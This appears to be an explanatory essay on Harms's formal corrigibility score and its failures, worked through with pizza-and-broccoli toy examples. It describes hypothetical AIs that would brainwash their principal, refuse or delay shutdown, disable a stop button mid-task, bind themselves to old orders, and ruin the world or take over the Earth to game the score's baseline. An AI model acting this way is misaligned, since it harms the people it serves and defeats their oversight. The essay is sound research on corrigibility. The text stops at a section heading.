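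Freezing the prior doesn't determine how narrow it should be. Take the two sets of tastes from before, and suppose the prior gives pizza lovers 99% and broccoli lovers 1%. Alice orders broccoli. Pizza lovers do that by mistake 5% of the time and broccoli lovers do it on purpose 90% of the time, so the AI calculates an 85% chance that she prefers pizza. Without the baseline term, its best move is to bring pizza, which it estimates is worth 60 on average, compared with −30 for broccoli. The narrow prior makes it overrule a clear order. If the prior made the two tastes equally likely, the AI would calculate a 95% chance that she prefers broccoli and would bring broccoli.

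The original formula avoids this problem as long as the servants see only the order, because the baseline term cancels the credit for a dinner that would probably have pleased Alice whatever she asked for. So the prior is most dangerous in the version Skade was discussing. His emphasis on short-term goals helps, because people's requests on any given day are so varied that a prior over all of them would rarely put 99% on one. A prior fitted closely to a single principal would be much narrower. The closer the fit, the more of that principal's unusual orders the AI would treat as mistakes, and an order to shut down is likely to be among the most unusual.

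## From power to the corrigibility score: the penalty for changing values

Harms's measure of power describes one environment at a time and leaves out Alice's real values. To score an AI, he had to compare the environments that different policies bring about and add something to protect those values.

### Empowerment

An AI's policy affects which environments Alice is likely to end up in. Harms pretends, as he puts it, that the policy comes before everything else in the causal graph. For any policy π, he can then average power over the environments that π makes likely. From this he subtracts the average under the null policy, π₀, in which the AI does nothing:

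empowerment(π) = E[power(x)] − E[power(x′)], with x ~ P(X | π) and x′ ~ P(X | π₀)

An AI whose whole policy is judged in advance can still respond to what it learns. A doctor can follow a policy of giving a certain treatment to anyone with a certain symptom without revising the policy for each patient.

Suppose Alice has the servants who are right 70% of the time, and an AI trains them to be right every time. Her power rises from 23.4 to 42.5, so the AI's empowerment is about 19. If the training has a 50% chance of working and otherwise changes nothing, its empowerment is about 10. An AI that made the servants never bring what she ordered would have an empowerment of about −45. Harms doesn't work out these figures.

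Because power doesn't depend on the principal's real values, an AI that aims only to empower the principal has no inherent reason to brainwash them or to avoid doing so. Harms points out that the AI will change the principal's values if that happens to increase their power.

For example, suppose that Alice already has perfect servants, but 10% of her orders are mistaken. A drug would end the mistakes but also make her crave broccoli. It would raise her power from 42.5 to 50, because anyone in her position would then always order their favourite food. An AI that maximised empowerment would therefore give her the drug. Because the craving doesn't affect her power, the AI would have no preference between this drug and one that ended the mistakes without changing her tastes.

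### The similarity factor

Harms therefore wanted a penalty for changing the principal's values, and he based it on two probability distributions. P(V | π) is the probability that Alice will hold values V if the AI follows π, and P(V | π₀) is the probability if it does nothing. He used P rather than Q because the penalty is meant to protect the values she is actually likely to have. The similarity factor, sim, is 1 when the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they overlap less. It never reaches 0 because Harms assumed that every possible set of values always has at least a tiny probability.

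Many functions would fit this description. Harms gives exp(−D) as an example, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Calculating D means dividing the probability of each possible set of values under the AI's policy by its probability under the null policy, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by the probabilities under the AI's policy. D is 0 if nothing has changed and grows when the policy makes likely values that would otherwise have been unlikely, so exp(−D) falls from 1 toward 0.

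Harms gives no numbers for sim, but a simple case shows how it works. Suppose that if the AI did nothing, Alice would have a 90% chance of preferring pizza and a 10% chance of preferring broccoli.

| Chance that Alice prefers pizza under the AI's policy | sim |
|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.93 |
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.17 |
| Nearly 0% | 0.10 |

The score heavily penalizes turning Alice against pizza, but making sure that she loves it would lower the AI's score by only a tenth, because she probably liked pizza anyway.

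The factor can also miss a change in Alice's values, which Harms doesn't discuss, because it compares only the overall odds. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer pizza or broccoli, and the AI's policy is to find out which she prefers and make her prefer the other. The odds are still even afterwards, so sim is 1, even though the AI has certainly reversed her tastes. To detect this, the comparison would have to follow each possible Alice separately.

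### From a manipulation formula to the final score

Harms first used sim to define manipulation, which he thought should combine disempowerment with changes to values:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

The "max" part is the amount of power the policy takes away, or 0 if it takes none. A policy that takes 10 units of power from the principal and leaves their values alone has a manipulation of 11 / 1 − 1 = 10. One that leaves their power intact but lowers sim to 0.5 has a manipulation of 1. A policy that does both has a manipulation of 21. The 1 inside the brackets makes either kind of harm count on its own. Without it, an AI that rewired Alice's tastes without reducing her power would not increase its manipulation by doing so.

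Harms multiplied the two quantities because he didn't know how to weigh them against each other in a sum. He asked how much value modification 15 units of empowerment would be worth, and what the units would be. Multiplying spares him from naming an exchange rate, but the designer's choice of similarity function still sets one. For example, exp(−2D) would fit his description as well as exp(−D) does, but it would square every number in the right-hand column above. Making Alice's tastes a coin toss would then bring sim down to 0.36 instead of 0.60.

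He had meant the manipulation formula to replace the judgement behind the 200-point penalty in his handmade score. Instead, he gave up on fixed points altogether and went directly to a single formula:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

A policy gets a high corrigibility score if it gives the principal much more power than they would have under the null policy, in which the AI does nothing, while leaving their likely values close to what they would have been. The null policy has an empowerment of 0 and a sim of 1, so it scores 0. The score doesn't include the manipulation formula.

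Harms called this formalism "assuredly wrong" as soon as he had written it down. Besides his objections to sim, he listed several things the formalism lacks. It doesn't make the AI behave safely when its picture of the world is mistaken, though he considers this robustness an essential part of corrigibility. He guessed that such robustness means a policy stays stable when the AI's beliefs become noisier, but he hadn't worked out the details. The formalism also has no term for warning the principal about a result they failed to foresee, and it doesn't specify how the AI should behave if it believes the principal is dead.

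### What a product does to the ranking

Because sim multiplies empowerment, the score penalizes brainwashing but doesn't forbid it. Suppose Alice cares who cooks her food and won't allow the AI's machines into the kitchen. The AI could respect this and help her own cooks, giving an empowerment of 40. Or it could change what she cares about until she welcomed the machines, giving an empowerment of 100 and a sim of 0.5. The table gives the scores for both policies, the null policy and two harmful ones. Harms doesn't give any of these numbers.

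| Policy | Empowerment | sim | Corrigibility score | Manipulation formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Alice's own cooks | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Change her values, then bring in the machines | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reduce her power | −10 | 1 | −10 | 10 |
| Reduce her power and transform her values | −10 | 0.1 | −1 | 109 |

The AI gets 50 for changing Alice's mind and 40 for respecting it, so changing her mind is worthwhile unless sim falls below 0.4. This result is awkward because people who don't trust an AI are the most likely to limit what it can do for them, and the AI would gain the most from changing their values.

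The last two rows show a different problem. Multiplying a negative number by a fraction brings it closer to zero, so an AI that has already reduced Alice's power improves its score by scrambling her values as well. The manipulation formula correctly ranks the same two policies the other way round, and Harms lost that ranking when he replaced the formula with the simpler product.

An AI that could compare every policy and choose the best would not be affected by this, since doing nothing scores 0, which is higher than any negative score. But training by reward compares the policies that a half-trained agent happens to try, and many of these may do harm. Early in the reinforcement learning that Potham and Harms proposed, an agent could learn that changing its principal's values reduces the penalty for its mistakes. Dividing by sim when empowerment is negative would rank the bad policies correctly,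 but the policy that brings in the machines would still score highest.

### Good changes and bad changes

Harms's first complaint about sim was that it treats every change of values alike, even though people often want to change and want help doing it. If Alice asks an AI to teach her the history of philosophy, she may come to care about different things. However honestly the AI taught her, it loses as many points as if it had used a drug to produce the same change. Harms wrote that he knew of no better formalism and kept sim because it was good enough for toy problems. He thought somebody still had to find a measure that picks out the changes we dislike and leaves room for growth.

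*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that Harms understates the problem, because even telling someone a plain fact can change what they want. A later note in the essay acknowledges that this may be an overstatement and refers readers to a reply from Harms.

Harms's framework leaves some room for sharing facts. In the dinner example, values are ratings of outcomes, so if Alice hears that the kitchen has run out of cake, she orders something else but her ratings stay the same. An AI can tell her this without lowering sim. If the AI tells her that broccoli prevents a disease she fears, the effect on sim depends on how the designer has defined the outcomes. If the domain includes only what is on her plate, her rating for broccoli goes up, so the AI has changed her values. If the domain also includes her health, she has always preferred dinners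 that keep her well and has only learnt which dinners those are. A richer domain therefore lets the AI share more facts without lowering sim, but it doesn't help with philosophy, where the point may be to reconsider what matters.

The same essay suggests another standard of comparison, which is what the person would eventually conclude on their own with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. An AI would be giving counsel if it moved them towards those conclusions and manipulating them if it moved them away. This standard would allow the philosophy lessons, but the essay acknowledges that it gives no method for training an AI to care about something so abstract. The AI would also need its own opinion of what an ideal Alice would think. If it was sure of that opinion, it could push her towards it over her objections and count the result as counsel, much like the servant who knows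 that she wants vanilla.

One might instead ask that the AI be indifferent to what Alice ends up wanting, so that it informs her without steering her. The essay takes this seriously because it fits ordinary intuitions about manipulation well, but rejects it. A teacher explaining something new and difficult has to notice where the student is confused and look for a better explanation. The teacher is therefore trying to change the student's beliefs, and beliefs are hard to separate from desires.

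Harms noticed that sim could also make the AI work against changes that have already happened. Suppose an AI's lessons have moved Alice from a 90% chance of preferring pizza to an even chance. By the earlier table, its sim is now 0.6. With an empowerment of 100, the AI scores 60, and it could get back to 100 by brainwashing Alice into forgetting what she learnt. So the factor Harms introduced to prevent brainwashing gives the AI a reason to brainwash her. He listed this as a flaw and offered no separate answer to it.

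### Defending the principal against other people

Another objection, from a reader of the essay, is that the penalty treats the values Alice would have under the null policy as the ones she ought to have, even though other people may be trying to manipulate her while the AI does nothing. If they would have succeeded without the AI's help, an AI that protects her makes her values differ from that standard and is penalized, even if she asked for protection. The reader also wondered what the null policy would imply about the world in general, and so about how the principal's values would develop.

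Harms agreed and said the problem was worse than the reader had described. The AI couldn't even let the principal use general tools it had provided, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate the principal on behalf of the outsiders who would otherwise have influenced them.

For example, suppose that without the AI, a broccoli company's campaign would leave Alice with a 10% chance of preferring pizza. The AI builds her a fortress that keeps the campaign from reaching her, so her chance of preferring pizza stays at 90%. Then sim is 0.17, and if the fortress and everything else the AI does for her give an empowerment of 100, the score is 17. If the AI builds the fortress and then itself makes her love broccoli, as the campaign would have, sim is 1 and the score is 100.

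Harms's partial remedy was to shorten the comparison. He imagines an AI that consults a quantum coin every minute, with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that the coin makes it do nothing for that minute. Otherwise it acts normally. The null policy is then a one-minute freeze caused by the coin, and sim compares the principal's values with what they would be after such a freeze. Those are close to the principal's current values without the AI's influence at that instant. An AI scored this way could build a fortress when asked, because in any given minute the principal's values would be nearly the same as if it had frozen, even if over the years they moved far from what they would have been had it never acted.

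This also deals with the incentive to reverse what Alice has learnt. If the AI froze now, she would keep the values her lessons gave her, so the standard includes those values and erasing them would lower sim. Over long periods, this standard also weakens the AI's motive to copy the brainwashing that a replacement AI might have done, a difficulty Harms raises when he extends the score through time. Ordinary teaching now incurs almost no penalty, since a minute of philosophy changes very little.

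Unfortunately, gradual manipulation incurs almost no penalty for the same reason. Harms doesn't calculate this, but with exp(−D) the penalty for a small change shrinks much faster than the change does. Suppose an AI lowers Alice's chance of preferring pizza from 90% to 10%, by a tenth of a percentage point each minute, which takes 800 minutes, or a little over 13 hours. Making the change in one step gives a sim of 0.17. Making it gradually gives a sim above 0.99999 each minute, and multiplying all 800 values still gives about 0.998. Harms also wanted the AI to care mainly about the principal as they are at present, and such an AI would have little reason to plan gradual manipulation for a later benefit. It could still end up manipulating Alice if the most empowering action each minute happened to shift her preferences in the same direction.

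The remedy also fails in emergencies. If an intruder is about to inject Alice with a drug that changes her tastes, the AI has to act within the minute. If it froze, the injection would go ahead, so stopping the intruder counts as changing her values. The AI scores higher under this version if it has already built the fortress.

### What the reader had expected

The reader who raised the point about outside manipulators also felt "a bit rug-pulled", given the optimistic tone of Harms's earlier essays. They had long been sceptical of corrigibility proposals because these are meant to avoid the need to understand human values. If we don't understand human values, they asked, how can we stop our own AIs or other AIs from manipulating those values? They took Harms's work as a sign that the worry was valid and that nobody had made much progress on it over the years.

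Harms apologised and asked which passages had given the wrong impression. The reader quoted his statements that corrigibility is a single, intuitive property and that his intuitive notion of it leads straightforwardly to a formal measure. The reader acknowledged that Harms had also called the measure lacking, and that they might have read too much into the other statements. They would have preferred a warning that his notion of corrigibility depends heavily on not manipulating the principal's values, and that this part is still far from understood.

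In reply, Harms conceded that an AI using his formalism would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them. He still thinks corrigibility avoids the need to write down a model of those values in advance. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the AI learning what counts as a disruption, which sim doesn't define. Even an AI that could predict Alice's values perfectly couldn't use sim to distinguish a change caused by a good lesson from one caused by a drug.

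Harms had also argued that training should rely more on examples than on formulas. The reader asked how he would collect examples of non-manipulation when people disagree about what it is. A dataset could mix several incompatible ideas, and which one the AI learned would be a matter of luck. Harms accepted that the collection would begin as a hodgepodge, but one of conservative and uncontroversial cases. He would choose a small set of familiar tasks, try to list every way of manipulating somebody within them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. Its makers could then gradually add situations in which it may act. This would limit the damage from a bad definition, but the AI would at first do little outside the listed situations.

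### An approved amount of influence

Another reader suggested letting the instruction determine how much influence is acceptable. A principal who asks an AI to teach them philosophy expects it to influence them somewhat. The AI should neither go out of its way to keep them from changing their minds nor use carefully chosen framings to sway them. The reader imagined the AI comparing simple ways of carrying out the instruction, seeing how much each would affect the principal's values, and choosing one with a typical effect. The penalty would apply to interpretations with unusually large effects, but not to straightforward measures to protect the principal's safety or ability to communicate. If the AI wasn't sure how much influence the principal wanted, it would ask.

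In the formula, this would mean replacing the null policy with the ordinary ways of doing what the principal asked. The lessons would no longer lower sim, as long as they changed Alice about as much as lessons normally do.

Harms thought the idea was promising but worried about the details. He imagined a Propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its principal into holding certain values. If a request to learn philosophy permits the AI a limited amount of influence over the principal's values, the AI could use that influence to instill the Propagandist's values and collect the resources. This would score well, because the resources would let the AI do more for the principal, raising empowerment, and the change in values would stay within the limit.

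The reader answered that the way the AI influences someone should be unsurprising, as well as the amount, which would rule out a secret deal with the Propagandist. They also thought that an AI free enough to profit from changing its principal's values already had too much freedom. But they didn't think the AI should necessarily refuse the Propagandist's offer. It could put the offer to the principal, who might consider the new values an improvement and the payment free money, like a smoker whose insurer offers to pay them to quit.

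This handles the Propagandist better than any version of sim does, because the principal gets to decide. But it relies on "ordinary" meaning something harmless. If most of the ways an AI could teach philosophy leave students thinking like the AI, a typical lesson will too. The proposal also sets no standard for influence that doesn't come from an instruction, such as the effect on Alice of living for years with a machine that does whatever she asks.

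## Whether an AI with this score lets itself be shut down

Harms first tried the score on the three-step shutdown problem, in which the AI acts, the principal acts, and the AI acts again. He treats the AI's policy as two choices made at once, an early action and a lookup table for the late action. The table has an entry for every combination of what the principal might want and might do. For example, one entry gives the AI's response if the principal wants paperclips but presses the red shutdown button.

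This assumes that the AI knows the principal's values by the time it responds. Harms thought the assumption was harmless. The principal's real values appear in the score only in the similarity factor, so he reasoned that the AI's response would depend only on what the principal did. In 2025 he found that this reasoning was mistaken, and that an AI able to compare the principal's values with their action could score higher by ruining the world. The argument below holds for an AI that responds only to the principal's actions.

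### Why the AI waits

Harms doesn't give numbers for this problem, but a small example shows how the argument works. Suppose the AI can shut down, make paperclips or make staples. For each outcome, a different third of the people Q might produce rate it at 100 and the other two at 0. They ask for what they want 90% of the time and for each of the other outcomes 5% of the time. Under the null policy, the AI makes nothing, whatever anyone says, so the principal has no power. The AI thinks there is a 99% chance that the real principal wants it to shut down and a 1% chance that they want paperclips.

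| What the AI does | Principal's power | sim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down at once, before the principal speaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Frightens the principal into pressing the button | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes paperclips if the principal presses the button, and obeys other orders | 28.3 | 1 | 28.3 |
| Waits and obeys | 56.7 | 1 | 56.7 |
| Helps the principal give orders without mistakes, then waits and obeys | 66.7 | 1 | 66.7 |
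| Makes the principal 99% likely to want paperclips, then waits and obeys | 56.7 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Shutting down at once would almost certainly please the principal, but it scores 0 because the AI would do it whatever the principal said. An AI that aimed to satisfy the principal would shut down immediately, since it estimates that doing so is worth 99 and that waiting is worth only 90, because the principal sometimes misspeaks. The corrigibility score ignores the 99% and averages over the people in Q, two-thirds of whom want something other than a shutdown. The AI can serve them only if it is still running when they speak.

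Harms concluded that the AI would use its early action to protect the principal's values, help them express themselves, and put itself in a position to rearrange the world to suit many different wishes. If the principal then says "shut down please", the AI shuts down, because doing so gives this principal power.

He also considered the ideal case, in which the principal's action reveals their values completely and the AI can bring about any outcome. Power is then approximately

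E[v(best outcome by v) − v(best outcome by v′)], with v ~ Q and v′ ~ Q

The environment no longer appears in the formula, because no change to it could make the principal's orders clearer or more effective. The subtracted part worried Harms because an AI could also raise the formula's result by making the world that is best by one set of values terrible by the others. He wasn't sure how much this mattered and wrote that it needed more thought.

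Harms's score does better than utility indifference on one of the requirements that Soares and colleagues set, which is that an AI should make sure its successors also obey the shutdown button. An indifferent AI won't give up anything to do this. With Harms's score, a successor that kept making paperclips after somebody pressed the button would lower the AI's score as much as if the AI had ignored the button, so the AI has a reason to build obedient successors.

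### "Kinda"

Harms concluded that the score "kinda" makes an AI that accepts shutdown. His reservation was that the AI is supposed to do useful work before it is told to shut down, and this one doesn't. It might build a factory that could make paperclips or staples, but it won't start production, because nobody has asked for either. The principal has only one action in the three-step problem, so they can't order paperclips and later stop production.

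The gaps Harms listed in the score also cause trouble in this small problem. Suppose the AI has confused two commands, so that it makes staples when told to shut down and shuts down when told to make staples. By its own calculation, waiting and obeying still scores 56.7. In fact, the people who want paperclips get them 90% of the time, everybody else gets what they want 5% of the time, and the principal's power is 0. A robustly corrigible AI would take the principal's shouting as a sign that something had gone wrong, but this one consults its table, which may have no entry for shouting that leads to a shutdown.

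The score has no term for warnings, but it gives the AI some reason to warn the principal about unforeseen results before they give an order. If a paperclip factory would poison a river, and the domain includes the river, telling the principal makes their orders fit their values better. Help of this kind raises the score from 56.7 to 66.7 in the table. But an AI that notices the danger to the river only after the order has no later step in which to ask the principal about it.

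Harms also left open what the AI should do when the principal is dead. A dead principal's actions don't depend on their values, so their power is 0 whatever the AI does. If the AI is 99% sure that the principal is dead, its choices can only affect its score through the 1% chance that the principal is alive, so it will go on preparing for orders as if the principal were certainly alive. If it is completely sure the principal is dead, every policy scores the same, and it has no more reason to stop than to do anything else.

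### Scoring many periods

Harms divides time into periods so that the principal can give more than one order. Each period *t* has its own values, actions and environment. The values in one period affect those in the next only through the environment, for instance by changing the state of the principal's brain. A single domain still covers all of time, because people can care about the future and the past.

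Power and empowerment work as before, except that each period treats what happens in the other periods as part of its surroundings. Harms then takes a plain average over all *T* periods:

averageCorrigibility(π) = (1/T) × Σₜ empowermentₜ(π) × sim(P(Vₜ | π), P(Vₜ | π₀))

An AI that maximises this average would go wrong in several ways, and Harms thought each was a good reason to reject it.

Old orders keep some influence on the AI. Suppose the principal tells it on the first day to make paperclips, and the best way to empower that day's principal is to turn everything within reach into paperclips. The first day counts as much as any other, so the AI will always have some inclination to do this. Harms wrote that no number of later commands, such as "I changed my mind", could erase the first. He wasn't sure whether this was good or bad, since it would also stop a principal with a brain tumour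 from undoing an earlier command to make the world good.

The anonymous essay *Why should corrigible agents favor the present*, a draft of which Harms reviewed, shows how stubborn an AI is if it gives equal weight to commands from all times. A principal tells the AI to ask every day for a year which fruit to buy. For 364 days the answer is apples. On the last day the price of apples soars, and the principal says oranges. The AI weighs 364 requests for apples against one for oranges, so the principal would have to ask for oranges 364 more times before it switched.

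Harms's average can favour counting orders as votes. Suppose an AI receives one order a day from Monday to Wednesday and buys fruit once, on Wednesday night. Half the people in Q rate apples at 100 and oranges at 0, the other half do the reverse, and everybody orders the fruit they prefer. An order that decides the purchase gives that day's principal a power of 50. The AI expects each day's real order to be equally likely to be for apples or oranges.

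| Rule the AI follows | Monday's power | Tuesday's power | Wednesday's power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest order wins | 0 | 0 | 50 | 16.7 |
| The first order wins | 50 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| The majority wins | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Under majority rule, each day's order decides the purchase whenever the other two disagree, which is half the time. If the AI instead expects apples nine times in ten, the other two orders rarely disagree, and majority rule's average falls to 9. Obeying the latest order then does better than majority rule, but it only ties with obeying the first order and ignoring all corrections.

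**The AI may refuse to shut down** if later principals could still use it. In the three-step problem, nobody needs the AI after it shuts down. With more periods, a shutdown deprives every later principal of a powerful and obedient AI. Suppose there are ten days, and each day's principal cares only about whether the AI makes paperclips that day, makes staples that day, or shuts down for good. Every principal gives accurate orders. On the first day, the principal tells the AI to shut down for good, as the AI expected. The AI may still refuse, because obeying would leave the principals of the next nine days without it.

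| What the AI does with an order to shut down | Day 1 | Each of days 2 to 9 | Day 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Always ignores it and makes paperclips | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Ignores it until the last day | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 36.7 |

So the AI with the best average lets the principal shut it down only when nobody would want the AI afterwards. It may also refuse to use up resources that a later principal might want. If Alice asks for a bridge every day, the AI could keep the steel in case she asks for a ship tomorrow. It could do this however sure it is that Alice will want another bridge, because it imagines future principals with values from Q regardless of the evidence about her.

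Harms (2024), in *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, says that a corrigible AI should ultimately obey even a command that will predictably disempower the principal, and asks whether his formula captures this. An order to shut down permanently is one such command. The three-step version of the score does capture this requirement, but the average over many periods does not.

**The AI may copy another AI's brainwashing.** The similarity factor compares the principal's values with what they would be if the AI did nothing. Over a long period, a principal whose AI did nothing would presumably switch it off and build one that worked. If the replacement would have gradually changed the principal's values, the existing AI has to make the same changes to keep the similarity factor high.

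Harms noticed that this could be self-reinforcing. The replacement would probably resemble the existing AI, so once the existing AI decides to brainwash its principal, it has more reason to expect that the replacement would have done the same. That makes brainwashing look more like the normal course of events.

### Putting the weight on the present

Harms tried to fix this by giving the present period much more weight than the past and the future. But the AI chooses its policy only once, and that policy covers every period equally, so no period counts as the present.

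His solution starts by splitting the policy into parts, one for each period, and requiring all the parts to be identical. The AI can still behave differently on different days, but only if it sees something different. For example, it could follow the rule "if I can see what I did on Monday, say 'late', and otherwise say 'early'". This is realistic, because a machine can tell the time only from clocks, memories and other evidence.

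The AI will then have some opinion, based on that evidence, about which period it is in. Harms replaces the plain average with one that weights each period by the probability that it is the current one. He describes this in words, but it comes to

Σₜ P(now is t) × empowermentₜ(π) × sim(P(Vₜ | π), P(Vₜ | π₀))

The more certain the AI is about what time it is, the more it acts for the present principal alone. The AI acts twice in each period, once before the principal and once after, so it also needs a belief about which of the two actions it is taking.

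This changes the result of the ten-day example. An AI that is 95% sure it is day 1, and divides the rest evenly among the other days, scores 63.3 for obeying the order to shut down and about 33.5 for putting it off until the last day. Obeying scores higher as long as the AI puts a little more than half of its probability on today.

Harms thought that focusing the AI entirely on the present might go too far, and wondered whether giving other times a little weight would make it check with its principal more often. He also suggested combining present-focused empowerment with a milder penalty for manipulating past and future principals. He hoped this would keep the AI's actions limited in scope, but called it wishful thinking. He later asked whether the repair was philosophically coherent, how uncertain the AI should be about the time, and whether he had unknowingly chosen a decision theory (a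 theory of how an agent should choose) for it.

An AI that served only the present principal might also do nothing at all. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* points out that every command takes time to arrive, if only because sound takes time to travel, so the person who gave an order is already in the past when the AI hears it. Making the present a bit longer doesn't help much, because the AI would forget the order thirty seconds later. The essay also rejects having the AI assume that the principal still wants what they asked for, because an AI that acts on guesses about the principal's wishes runs into the problem of fully updated deference.

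Harms's formula partly answers this, though he doesn't discuss it. Doing nothing counts as an action, so silence can carry information. Suppose that on Monday Alice tells the AI to clean the house all week. On Wednesday, the people in Q who want the cleaning to continue say nothing, and nine in ten of those who want it to stop say so. Half of Q wants each outcome, rating it at 100 and the other at 0. An AI that keeps cleaning unless somebody stops it then gives Wednesday's principal a power of 45. An AI that stops unless it is told again to clean gives them 0, because nobody repeats Monday's order. The AI uses Q and not its opinion of Alice, so it isn't guessing what she wants, but it does rely on people to speak up when they disagree.

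The length of a period matters too, especially if the principal is a group. *A structural similarity between two open corrigibility*, a companion essay by Harms, describes five people who take turns telling an AI whether to take action A or B. Four choose A and the last chooses B. If each vote has its own period and later orders take priority, the AI does B. If they had spoken in the opposite order, it would have done A. A group like this would therefore need periods long enough to hold a whole vote. But if a single person says A four times and then B, doing B is probably right.

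None of this explains why the present principal should have priority, which Harms listed as an open question. *Why should corrigible agents favor the present* considers several reasons and finds them all incomplete. One is that people usually know more today than they did yesterday, but a student who forgets things over the summer should still be able to correct an AI in August. If knowledge were the reason, the AI could also ignore today's order because tomorrow's principal will know even more. Courts generally let a later law override a conflicting earlier one, but the usual justifications for that don't settle the question for an AI.

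The essay tentatively concludes that giving priority to the present isn't essential. An AI that acts on every command after a short delay can still be corrigible, as long as later commands eventually override earlier ones. The principal must still be able to correct it, which rules out an AI that takes billions of years to respond and one that permanently binds itself to somebody's wishes as they were at a fixed moment.

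### Serving today's principal forever

Skade objected that Harms's repair would produce that kind of binding. An AI that cares only about the principal of 6 November 2025 will foresee that on 7 November it will care about the principal of that day instead. On 6 November it would see this as a change to its goals, which AIs tend to resist, so it would probably modify itself overnight to keep serving the principal of 6 November.

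Harms first answered that he thought a corrigible AI would point out this feature of its design if it believed the principal didn't know about it, and ask whether they wanted to fix it. If the principal already knew, the AI would leave the feature as it was, since the principal could change it at any time.

Under Harms's formula, an AI that cares about a single period treats everything that happens later as just another part of the domain, like Alice's dinner. Whether it modifies itself therefore depends on what the principal's action reveals about the future they want. It will modify itself to obey today's principal over all their future selves if the principal makes clear that they want this, but not if they make clear that it should listen to their future selves.

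The difficult case is an ordinary order such as "make paperclips", which doesn't mention the future. Harms said the outcome depends on how the imagined people in Q behave. He agreed that there is a problem if almost everybody in Q who would say "make paperclips" cares only about paperclips.

Suppose an AI is ordered to make paperclips. Paperclip fanatics rate an AI that binds itself to the order at 100 and one that stays open to correction at 50. Everyone else who might give the order rates the first at −100 and the second at 100. Without the baseline term, the AI scores higher by binding itself if more than 80% of the people in Q who would give this order are fanatics. Subtracting the baseline term can lower this threshold, because it rewards outcomes that would be hated by people who would have ordered something else.

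Real people who order paperclips are almost never fanatics, but the formula uses Q, which gives more weight to values with short descriptions. "As many paperclips as possible" is very short. "A box of paperclips by Friday, without hurting anyone, unless I change my mind" is longer, and its last clause would keep the AI open to correction. The weighting in Q makes the problem worse. Drawing Q from records of ordinary human goals, as Skade later suggested, would make it less serious.

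### Stopping in the middle of a task

Skade accepted Harms's reply about the present, though he still had general worries, including whether anyone could train a competitive AI that cared only about the short term. After Harms answered his question about forcing Alice to order pizza, Skade wrote that the single-period case looked fine to him. He then asked about the original problem, which was how to give an AI a task, tell it to shut down while it was working, and have it obey. He thought the hard part was keeping the AI from preventing the second order, since finishing the task would better fulfill the first. He asked whether Harms's formula could be extended to cover this, and roughly how.

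A two-day version shows why this is hard. On Monday the principal, who has the same values as before and makes no mistakes, chooses between paperclips, staples and shutdown. On Tuesday, if work is under way, they can let it continue or stop it. If they stop it, the AI makes nothing. Monday's principal has a power of 66.7 if their order is sure to take effect, but 46.7 if there is a 30% chance that Tuesday's principal will stop the work. Tuesday's principal has a power of 33.3 if the AI listens to them and 0 if it has disabled the stop button.

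Under the plain average, the AI does better by disabling the button if it thinks the chance of a stop is more than 50%, so it resists the principals most likely to correct it. Harms's repair makes this worse. If the AI puts 90% of the weight on Monday while it is Monday, it does better by disabling the button even when the chance of a stop is only 6%. If it puts all the weight on Monday, any chance of a stop is enough. On Tuesday the AI will care about Tuesday's principal, but the button will already be disabled.

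Harms's earlier reply suggests a way out if Monday's principal values being able to stop the AI, which nobody in the two-day example does. If most of the people in Q who would order paperclips on Monday would also hate to lose the stop button, disabling it would lower Monday's power, and the AI would leave it alone. But the AI's obedience would again depend on which imaginary people Q contains.

Harms replied that his answer was "turning into a long thing full of math" and might become a separate post. While working through a toy problem at Skade's request, he found the flaw in the power formula. Skade wrote in the comments on the essay describing the flaw that he would still like a rough answer to his original question.

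## How maximising the score ruins the world

While working on Skade's toy problem, Harms noticed that an AI could raise its principal's measured power by making the world terrible. He had published the formula on 9 June 2024 and published this discovery on 19 November 2025. He apologised to anyone he had misled, put warnings on the original essays, and added a note to *0. CAST* that the formalism had "failed catastrophically".

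The problem is the baseline term, which Harms subtracted so that a powerless principal would score zero. The baseline measures how well things turn out for someone, so an AI can raise the score by making things turn out worse for them.

### Why obedience looked best

Harms makes two simplifying assumptions. The principal's order reveals their values completely, and the AI is powerful enough to bring about any outcome it chooses. The AI's behaviour is then a rule, *f*, which takes the principal's values and the values revealed by their order, and returns an outcome. Power becomes

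E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))], with v ~ Q and v′ ~ Q

In the first term, the stand-in's values *v′* replace the principal's values, while the order reveals *v*. In the baseline term, the stand-in supplies both the values and the order, so they always agree. Both terms use *v* to rate their outcomes.

In 2024 Harms had reasoned that the AI would do best by ignoring the values and carrying out the order. In the first term, the order reveals the values used to judge the outcome, so carrying it out makes this term as large as possible. In the baseline term, the AI sees only *v′* and can't tell which values will be used to judge the result, so it can't deliberately produce one that scores badly on them. If it tried to lower the baseline by not carrying out orders, it would risk lowering the first term too, because the same rule produces both.

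That last step is wrong, because the AI can usually tell the two terms apart. The values and the order always agree in the baseline, but in the first term they agree only when *v* and *v′* are the same. So the AI can keep the first term high by obeying whenever the values and the order disagree, and lower the baseline by making the world as bad as possible whenever they agree. When *v* and *v′* are the same, it ruins the world in the first term too, but the two terms are then equal and cancel out, so this doesn't lower the score.

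Harms was right that the AI can't single out *v* for harm, but it can still do harm by choosing an outcome that is bad according to most of the values in Q.

The formula often includes imagined people whose orders conflict with their values, but a real principal who asks for paperclips normally wants paperclips, so the AI ruins the world. Harms thought an easy way to do this would be for the AI to modify itself so that nobody could correct it, then turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage. He also listed taking over the Earth, possibly torturing people, and trying to do the same to aliens.

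### A world with three wishes

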